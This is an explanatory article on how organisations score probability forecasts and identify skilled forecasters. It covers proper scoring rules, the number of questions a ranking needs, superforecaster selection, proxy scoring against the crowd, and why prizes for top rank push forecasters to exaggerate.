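# Identifying the best forecasters with scoring rules, competitions and prediction markets

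## How forecasts are scored and what makes a score reward honesty

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before the end of the year. Intelligence agencies, companies and research groups collect such forecasts, sometimes from more than a thousand people at once, and some now collect them from AI systems too. The forecasters disagree, so these organizations have to work out whom to believe.

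The usual way to identify good forecasters is to score their forecasts. An organiser writes questions that each describe an event and a deadline precisely enough for people to agree later on whether the event happened. Forecasters state a probability for each event. After the deadline, the organiser settles each question by deciding whether the event happened, and a formula called a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The organiser learns very little from one question, since a dry day does not show that a 70% chance of rain was a bad forecast. An average over many questions is much better evidence.

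The quality of the evidence depends on the scoring formula, because forecasters know the formula and adapt to it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described how this happened at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to work out the weather, so they were tempted into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a score that would give them no reason to do this.

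### Proper scoring rules

The most obvious scoring formula, which gives each forecaster the probability they placed on whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Someone who said there was a 70% chance of rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. If 70% is what they believe, they expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they say 100% instead, they score 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so they expect 0.70. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore maximises their expected score by claiming to be certain of it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the guide to scoring on a large public forecasting website, gives a similar example in which a forecaster who knows that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six expects 0.72 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5%.

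Brier's remedy was to square the gap between forecast and outcome. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not):

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. No other report beats 0.21 either. If the forecaster's belief is q, the expected Brier score for a report of p works out as

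(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and nothing the forecaster says can change the second term. The first term vanishes only when p equals q, so a misreport costs exactly the square of its size. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2; the version here is half of that. Work on competitions often uses the quadratic score, which is one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.)

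A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, Good proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. It survives as the logarithmic score:

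Logarithmic score = −ln(probability placed on what happened)

Lower scores are again better in this form, though Metaculus drops the minus sign so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected score of 0.61 if they honestly report 70%, and 0.76 if they report 90%. Reporting 100% has an infinitely bad expected score, because the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, and they would have given that outcome zero probability.

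All of this assumes that forecasters want only the best expected score. A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites an earlier calculation in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes 90% does best by reporting about 64% under the quadratic rule. But in Bickel's own calculations, the distortion was small in many situations, and smallest under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first is a harder case, because a prize for the top score can reward exaggeration even when the scoring rule is proper.

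A proper rule can also easily stop being proper when it is changed to make scores easier to read. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI systems with human forecasters, and found that readers struggled with Brier scores because their units are squared probabilities. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) introduced a replacement, the Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The post originally described the index as strictly proper on the grounds that it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but the institute withdrew that claim in March 2026. On a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the score depends only on the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome. This is the naive rule again, under which someone who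 believes 70% should say 100%. Over many questions, the incentive to exaggerate weakens because the formula takes the square root of the average Brier score rather than of each score.

The timing of a question's settlement can also reward dishonest forecasts. On Metaculus a forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the site averages the score over the period in which the question is open. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", for example, can settle as Yes at any time but as No only at the end. If the averaging stopped at settlement, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% in the early years, when only a Yes could end the question, and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore keeps averaging until the scheduled close and gives a score of zero for each day after an early settlement.

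### Why proper rules can disagree about who is best

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a forecaster who always states the true chance will come first in the long run under any of them. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank such forecasters differently, however much data the organiser gathers.

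Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which the true chance of an event is 70%, one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The 51% forecaster has the better expected score under the quadratic rule. The order reverses under the spherical rule, which divides the naive score by √(p² + (1 − p)²) to make it proper. The table gives the expected scores for these two reports, for an honest report of 70% and for a report of 100%, under every rule covered so far.

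| Report (true chance 70%) | Naive rule (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.504 | 0.246 | 0.685 | 0.713 |
| 70% | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.762 |
| 90% | 0.660 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.729 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.700 |

The report of 51% misses by 19 points and the report of 90% by 20, so they get nearly the same Brier score. Other rules also take the direction of the error into account. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that when two reports miss by the same amount on either side of the truth, the logarithmic rule gives the better score to the more cautious report, the spherical rule gives it to the more confident one, and the Brier score treats them alike. An organisation that picks a rule is therefore also choosing which kind of error to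 penalise more.

The choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores matters most for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same move worsens their Brier score by less than 0.02 if the event doesn't happen. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the choice a value judgement, because someone who uses the logarithmic score is treating 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while someone who uses the Brier score is treating them as nearly the same. Metaculus chose logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, one forecast of 0%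 on something that then happens permanently ruins a forecaster's average. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions.

On a single yes/no question, the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules always rank forecasters in the same order, as Bickel shows, because whoever placed more probability on the actual outcome scores better under all three. The rankings can differ when scores are added up over several questions, because the rules penalise the same miss by different amounts. Over five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for multiple-choice answers, Bickel found that the three rules ranked the students almost identically, with correlations above 0.99 between the rankings of total scores.

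The Brier and logarithmic rankings agreed much less for forecasts of world events. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) compared ten volunteers who had all answered the same 21 questions on a public forecasting site, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two rankings. The forecaster who ranked third by Brier score came last by logarithmic score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The correlation might well be higher in a larger group. The Stanford students also had good reason to avoid extreme forecasts, since their instructors graded them by the logarithmic rule. Still, in a group like this one, an organiser who chose the rule after seeing the forecasts could largely determine who won.

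### Easy questions and hard ones

A forecaster can also get a good average by answering easy questions. Someone who knows only how often a kind of event happens, and always states that frequency b, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, with no difference in skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing special about the coin flips averages about 0.125, against 0.149 for someone who knows only the frequencies. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster with no insight into the rare events could match that 0.125 by sorting the coin flips into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance. Perfect foresight about rare events would be a far more remarkable ability, but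 it lowers the average Brier score by only about 0.024.

The difficulty of forecasting an event also changes with time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests AI systems on events that prediction markets also cover, notes that the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before, so a late forecaster will usually look better than an early one. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from the same set of forecasting situations.

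Meteorologists have long tried to correct for difficulty with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Dividing causes the problem because the divisor can depend on how the questions come out. The organiser can safely subtract an amount that the forecaster's own report cannot affect, since this changes the score of every possible report equally and the honest report remains the best.

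Metaculus calculates a peer score by taking the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracting the average of that logarithm for everyone else on the question, and multiplying by 100. If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +63, +20 and −84. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero before rounding. An easy question raises everyone's logarithmic score, and subtracting the average cancels that advantage. With only two participants, the same calculation gives Metaculus's head-to-head score, which measures how much better one forecaster or team did than another. A forecaster who said 90% against a rival's 80% gains about 12 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't.

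*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a slightly different baseline: the median of the 11 forecasts that other people made just before the one being scored. This also solves most of the timing problem. All such scores depend on who the other forecasters are, so +20 against experts is a better result than +20 against beginners.

Scores are harder to compare when two groups never answered the same questions. In that case, ForecastBench uses an adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). The comparison therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises this concern about the benchmark's superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments),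 who answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones.

A single average also mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In Brier's own data, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration but no discrimination, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

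### Tournaments, markets and three tests

Organisations collect forecasts mainly through tournaments and prediction markets. In a tournament, forecasters state probabilities and the organiser scores them. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the organiser has to infer beliefs from prices and skill from trading records.

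Witkowski and colleagues give a forecasting competition two aims. It should reward honest reports, and the best forecaster should win. A proper scoring rule achieves the first aim if each forecaster's reward is their own score. The second aim is undefined until the organiser chooses a scoring rule, because the rule determines who counts as best.

The third test is that the system should need few questions, and here the numbers are sobering. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, measure accuracy as one minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true chances. They suppose that everyone reports honestly and that the highest total quadratic score wins. If the questions are independent, the winner will be within ε of the best forecaster's accuracy, except with probability δ, whenever the number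 of questions is at least

2 ln(n/δ) / ε²

where n is the number of forecasters. For 100 forecasters, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, that comes to about 1,520 questions. Raising the field to 1,000 forecasters adds only about 460 more, but halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the total. And 0.1 is a generous allowance: a forecaster who misses every true chance by 30 points falls only 0.09 short of perfection. The formula guarantees enough questions for the worst case, so an ordinary tournament may manage with fewer. The site that Merkle and Steyvers studied had over 1,000 forecasters and a little over 200 questions, and most of its forecasters answered only some of them.

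## Choosing the questions and telling skill from luck

### How many questions a ranking needs

The number of questions an ordinary tournament needs depends mostly on how far apart its forecasters are in skill. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. The first says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The second is always 10 points off, saying either 40% or 60%. When they say 60%, they score 0.16 if the event happens, 0.09 better than the first forecaster, and 0.36 if it doesn't, 0.11 worse. On average, the second forecaster scores 0.01 worse per question, but luck moves the gap on a single question by 0.10 in either direction, ten times the difference in skill.

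Luck averages out slowly. Over N questions, the better forecaster expects a total lead of 0.01 × N, while the standard deviation of that lead (the typical size of the luck in it) is 0.10 × √N. If the questions are independent, the lead roughly follows a bell curve, and the better forecaster will be ahead with 95% probability once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. That requires

N = (1.645 × 0.10 / 0.01)² ≈ 270

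MacKay (2025) works through the same case in *Who has the best probabilities* and finds that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. The worse forecaster wins whenever more than 55% of the events go the way they leaned, which can easily happen in 100 coin flips.

Smaller differences in skill take far more questions to detect. A forecaster who is always 20 points off falls behind with 95% probability after about 70 questions. For one who is always 5 points off, this takes about 1,080 questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests AI forecasters on 1,417 questions and can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score.

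In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so an organiser can only compare forecasters with each other. By MacKay's simple rule, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ over N questions, the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation due to luck of at most δ/√N. For two people who typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, that is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores is fairly good evidence that one is better. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup prediction contest among colleagues by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

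### Why the winner of a large field is often not the best

The winner of a large forecasting tournament may not be one of its best forecasters, even if the tournament has enough questions to rank two forecasters fairly reliably. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) showed this by simulating a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed every true probability by a fixed number of percentage points, upwards or downwards at random. One on one, a contestant who missed by 10 points beat one who missed by 15 about 78% of the time, and beat one who missed by 20 about 92% of the time. But among 300 contestants whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

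The 50% example shows how this can happen. Over 100 questions, the perfect forecaster totals exactly 25. A rival who is always 10 points off has an expected total of 26 and roughly a 15% chance of scoring below 25. If a hundred such rivals enter, each leaning up or down independently, about fifteen will beat the perfect forecaster. Rivals who are 20 points off have an expected total of 29, but luck gives their totals a standard deviation of about 2, so in a field of hundreds the winning total may be around 23. Adding more excellent forecasters hardly improves the chance that one of them wins, because they all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score.

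The paradox is strongest when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, the more accurate contestants soon became the most likely winners again, although people well down the ranking still won many contests. The model also assumes that contestants err independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to miss in the same direction, as Aldous acknowledges, so fewer of them will differ from the best in ways that happen to improve their scores.

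The best forecasters therefore probably do better in a real tournament than in the simulation. Even so, first place in one season of 100 questions is weak evidence of being the best. Taking the top ten instead of the winner doesn't solve the problem, because Aldous found a similar spread of ability among them. An organiser can learn much more by testing the leading group again on new questions, since luck in the first round doesn't improve scores in the second.

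### Choosing questions and handling gaps

Questions take work to write and are slow to resolve, so each one should separate the forecasters as much as possible. It can do this only if they disagree. If everyone says 98%, or everyone says 50% because nobody has relevant knowledge, they all get the same score and the organiser learns nothing about who is better.

Questions about rare events often have this problem, though not because of the rarity itself. If the true chance is p and the weaker forecaster always misses by d, the number of questions needed for 95% confidence becomes

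N ≈ 1.645² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

An organiser needs about 100 questions to tell a perfect forecaster from one who says 20% for events with a 10% chance. The number rises to over 500 if the imperfect forecaster says 4% for events with a 2% chance. Both forecasts double the true risk, but an error of 2 percentage points barely affects a Brier score.

For its geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, chose questions for which reasonable probability estimates lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Such questions are useful for comparing forecasters, but they are little help in identifying who is good at judging unlikely dangers.

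The sample-size formula also assumes independent questions, and ten questions about one election are close to one question. If the polls understate a party everywhere, a forecaster who leaned towards that party gains on all ten at once. Suppose that questions come in groups of m, and that luck on any two questions in a group has a correlation of r. Then N questions give only as much evidence as

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

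independent ones. With ten groups of ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, a tournament of 100 questions is worth about 18. The 270 questions in the first example would become almost 1,500. An organiser can do better by asking one or two questions about each of many unrelated events.

The time questions take to settle further limits which ones can be used. In the IARPA tournament, half of the questions closed within 81 days, which allowed organisers to rank forecasters after a season of about nine months. An organisation that cares about the distant future has to test people on short-term questions and hope that their skill carries over, which it seems to do in part. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration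 on long-term ones. For discrimination, the correlation was 0.44. Skill carried over less well between experts' own fields and other fields, with correlations of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

Most forecasters skip some questions, so the organiser has to decide how to score the ones they skip. Adding up Brier scores would treat a skipped question as a perfect forecast, because zero is the best possible score. If the organiser adds up quadratic scores instead, every answer earns points, which favours people who answer everything. Averages avoid both problems but are much noisier for people who answer few questions. In the first example, the standard deviation due to luck is 0.03 for an average over 10 questions and 0.01 for an average over 100. People with few answers will therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a table of averages, unless the organiser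 requires a minimum number of answers.

Peer scores make skipping fairer, because a skipped question counts as zero, which is the average score. Organizers must still choose whether to add or average each forecaster's scores. If they add them, forecasters have a reason to answer every question on which they expect to beat the others. If they average them, answering a question on which a forecaster has only a small advantage can lower their result, so they have a reason to skip it.

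The Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams in the IARPA tournament, instead gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the other forecasters in their group, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. It did the same for the days before someone's first forecast on a question. Everyone then had a score for every question, so totals and averages gave the same ranking. Forecasters who know nothing about a subject can skip its questions without much harm to their scores. The rule also keeps people who answer only a few questions near the middle of the ranking, however good those answers are. The project's top forecasters therefore had to be active as well as accurate, although activity is not itself a sign of skill. Among 515 of its forecasters, those who answered more questions tended to be slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions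 and the size of their errors.

### Whether skill lasts

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. At the end of each season, it invited the top 2% in each experimental group to become superforecasters and placed them in elite teams for the next season. The project won the tournament by a wide margin every year. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit this success to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms.

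The superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions and did not regress towards the average in either of the two years after they were ranked, according to the project's own report, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). If luck had decided the rankings, their advantage would have disappeared a year later. In the wider pool, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found that differences in skill were consistent over time. Their paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years.

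How stable forecasting skill appears depends on the test. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly divided each of their 515 forecasters' questions into two halves, and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. Skill was less stable from one season to the next. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared forecasters' end-of-season ranks and found correlations of 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Ranks by profit in the project's prediction markets were even less stable. The random split compares questions from the same seasons, so a forecaster who was working hard at the time would do well on both halves, but may have lost interest a year later.

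The superforecasters' record is surprisingly good given correlations of about 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4, that person should be only about one standard deviation above the mean in the next season, near the 83rd percentile. The elite teams probably explain some of the difference between this prediction and the superforecasters' actual results. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) had found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that working in teams improved accuracy, and the superforecasters now had each other as teammates. Their later results therefore reflect the benefits of being selected as well as their skill.

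The 515 forecasters worked alone, so their results are clearer evidence of individual skill. But they had all made at least two forecasts on ten or more questions, so the figure of 0.74 comes from fairly committed people and may not hold for casual visitors to a forecasting site.

### Quicker ways to find good forecasters

Waiting nine months for a ranking is often impractical, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 published correlations between such signs and accuracy. Excluding measures of past accuracy, the typical correlation was only 0.20. Because those studies used different people and questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared many of the measures on the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters. When a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they calculated it on half of a person's questions and used it to predict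 accuracy on the other half. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure made better forecasts.

| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 515 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | 515 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 515 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 515 |
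| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | 515 |
| Reasoning and number tests | 0.27 | 409 |
| Confident first forecasts (near 0% or 100%) | 0.15 | 515 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 | 409 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 | 379 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 | 515 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 404 |

Organisations often choose experts by their qualifications and confidence, which rank lowest in the table as guides to forecasting skill. How people forecast is a much better guide. Good forecasters return to their questions often and usually change their forecasts by small amounts. An organiser can observe these habits before any question settles, but they would become less informative if forecasters knew they counted towards selection, since anyone can make frequent small changes.

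#### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

The second row of the table comes from proxy scoring rules, which replace the outcome with the crowd's combined forecast. If c is the crowd's probability, a forecaster who says p gets a score of

(p − c)²

and lower is better. An outcome can only be 0 or 1, so even a perfect forecast of 50% misses it by half. A good crowd's probability will often be within a few points of the true chance, so comparing forecasters with it removes most of the luck. It also gives a score at once, which makes it especially useful for questions that won't settle for decades. In a 2017 test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers compared pairs of forecasters by their proxy scores on 30 questions. The one with the better proxy score was also more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

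A proxy score rewards honesty only if forecasters think the crowd is as likely to be too high as too low. Forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they expect c, the crowd's forecast, to be, and under that assumption this is the same as their own belief about the event. But someone who has good reason to believe 30%, and knows that the crowd will say 60%, gets the best score by saying 60%. The Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters on real outcomes, so they had no reason to copy the crowd. The correlation of 0.60 shows that closeness to the crowd was a sign of skill among people who were trying to be right. The correlation might well be lower in a contest that gave prizes for closeness.

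Proxy scores also penalise the rare forecaster who sees something everyone else has missed, though a second measure can help with this. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the signs of skill in one statistical model, the forecasters with the highest ratings were close to the crowd but bolder than average in their first forecasts. Closeness to the crowd remained useful even when the model included accuracy data from half of each person's questions, but the reasoning tests no longer added anything.

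Other researchers have tried to keep the speed of proxy scoring and improve the incentives. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, asked people to predict what others would believe. Forecasters can answer that question honestly and still be rewarded for matching the crowd. They found that small groups chosen for closeness to the crowd, and sometimes single forecasters, could be nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, instead wait for the outcomes and use them to build a better crowd forecast to score people against.

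#### Testing people before they forecast

Tests of reasoning can be given before anyone has made a forecast, so they are most useful at the start. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence measured before a tournament consistently predicted accuracy, but past performance became the better predictor as results came in.

Newer tests have produced much higher correlations than the 0.27 in the table. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people a set of tests lasting about 103 minutes and asked them to forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. Test results correlated 0.70 with accuracy. For a selection of the tests that took 17 minutes, the correlation was 0.61. One of the most informative tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances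 in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is the larger number. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67.

The difference from the older results probably has at least two causes. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and a test is less useful for predicting who will do well when few weak candidates take part. Merkle and colleagues also used a different kind of forecasting. They asked people to predict future values of a series of numbers, which is closer to the pattern and number puzzles in the tests than predicting a coup or a treaty is. A correlation of 0.67 in a general population therefore doesn't mean that the tests could pick the best political forecasters from a group of keen volunteers. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests gave more information about people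 of low ability than about people of high ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute has combined reasoning tasks with a few real forecasting questions in a one-hour exam. Its paper, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that the exam explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. According to Telling the Future's post of the same name, an earlier version explained more than 60% with the forecasting questions included and about 40% with the reasoning tasks alone. Much of the exam's predictive power therefore comes from the forecasting questions, and the organiser of the earlier version had to wait a month or more for them to settle.

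People who scored in the top 20% on the current exam forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that admitted only the top quarter would have rejected a third of the people a full tournament had identified as the best. The exam is better suited to narrowing thousands of applicants to a few hundred, who can then compete on enough questions to show which of them are skilled.

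## Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want the best expected score. Most contests reward a high rank instead. The Good Judgment Project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, ranks its entrants and pays the leaders. Witkowski and colleagues note that hardly anyone outside a laboratory pays every forecaster according to their score, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay out.

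Their simplest example is a contest between two forecasters on a single question. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. The other believes 90% and says so. If the first forecaster is honest, they win only when the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report anything above 90%, they win whenever it does happen.

| First forecaster's report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of winning |
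|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.160 | 20% |
| 89% | 0.168 | 20% |
| 91% | 0.172 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.200 | 80% |

Moving from 80% to 91% worsens the expected score by only 0.012 and quadruples the chance of winning. The rival can reason the same way and go higher. If both keep raising their reports, they reach 100%, and neither gains by lowering their report, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organiser then has two identical forecasts that neither forecaster believes, and has to award the prize by coin toss.

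### Caring about rank as well as score

Real forecasters usually care about both their score and their rank, and they don't know exactly what their rivals will say. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who each want a good score under a proper rule and also a bonus for beating the other. In their model, each forecaster should typically exaggerate by moving the reported probability towards 0% or 100%.

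A simple case shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a forecaster gives winning a weight of w and wants to maximise the average value of

(1 − w) × quadratic score + w × (1 for a win, 0 for a loss)

Suppose also that the rival is equally likely to report any probability, whatever happens. A report of p then wins with probability p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. This is the naive scoring rule again, so someone who cares only about winning should claim to be certain. Someone who believes q and cares about both does best by reporting

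p = q + w(2q − 1) / (2(1 − w))

or by stopping at 0% or 100% if the formula goes past them. A forecaster who believes 80% should say 87.5% if w is 0.2, 95% if it is a third, and 100% if it is 0.4 or more.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but a decision maker who understands the motive can correct for it. In the example with w = 0.2, multiplying the report by 0.8 and adding 0.1 recovers the belief, so 87.5% becomes 80% again. The correction requires knowing how much each forecaster cares about winning, though, and it fails at the extremes. Everyone who believes 90% or more reports 100%, so the decision maker can't tell their beliefs apart.

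### An entry designed to win

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams and could submit two sets of forecasts. Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. The top five won prizes.

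In a Kaggle interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf said he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, training the second on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times and looked for the pair of entries that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that submitting his honest probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and that the optimised pair raised it to 25%. Some of that gain may have come from having a second entry.

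The win is weak evidence for the method, which by Landgraf's own estimate would miss the prizes three times out of four. It is more worrying for an organiser that Landgraf chose his entries for their chance of a prize rather than their accuracy. He also spent time predicting his competitors that he could have spent predicting the games.

### Why no fixed formula for picking a winner is safe

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, whatever formula it uses to choose the winner, can make an honest report strictly better than every other report for all the beliefs that forecasters might hold. A contest is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

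The proof works by counting. In a contest with one yes/no question, if the rivals' reports are held fixed, any report a forecaster gives will win either way, win only on Yes, win only on No, or lose either way. With m questions there are 2^m combinations of outcomes, and a report wins or loses in each, so there are 2^(2^m) possible patterns of wins and losses. That is 16 for two questions, and it is finite for any number of questions, while there are infinitely many probabilities a forecaster could believe. So two different reports must win in exactly the same circumstances, and someone who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if they give the other. Against the rival who said 90%, for example, reports of 5%, 50% and 80% all win on No and lose on Yes.

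The theorem has limits. It allows deterministic contests in which honesty does as well as any other strategy. One example is a contest that always gives the prize to whoever signed up first, though that is useless for finding talent. The theorem also doesn't apply to contests that add a lottery, such as ELF and I-ELF, two designs by Witkowski and colleagues. Finally, the proof doesn't show how far forecasters in an ordinary contest will stray from their beliefs, which could be a long way or hardly at all.

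### Whether more questions bring honesty back

Defenders of ordinary contests often reply that the distortion fades as the number of questions grows. One lucky gamble can decide a contest of five questions, but over hundreds of questions the luck should average out and the accuracy lost by exaggerating should lower a forecaster's score. Aldous, who simulated the tournaments in which the best forecasters never won, wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

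Simulations in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) support this. A perfect forecaster competed against 30 weaker rivals in a contest of five questions, with prizes for the top three. Each question was about a quantity, so each forecast was a range of values with a centre and a width. The perfect forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after altering the width of two of them. Pure chance would give about 10%. Distorting a single forecast helped much less in contests with more than about ten questions.

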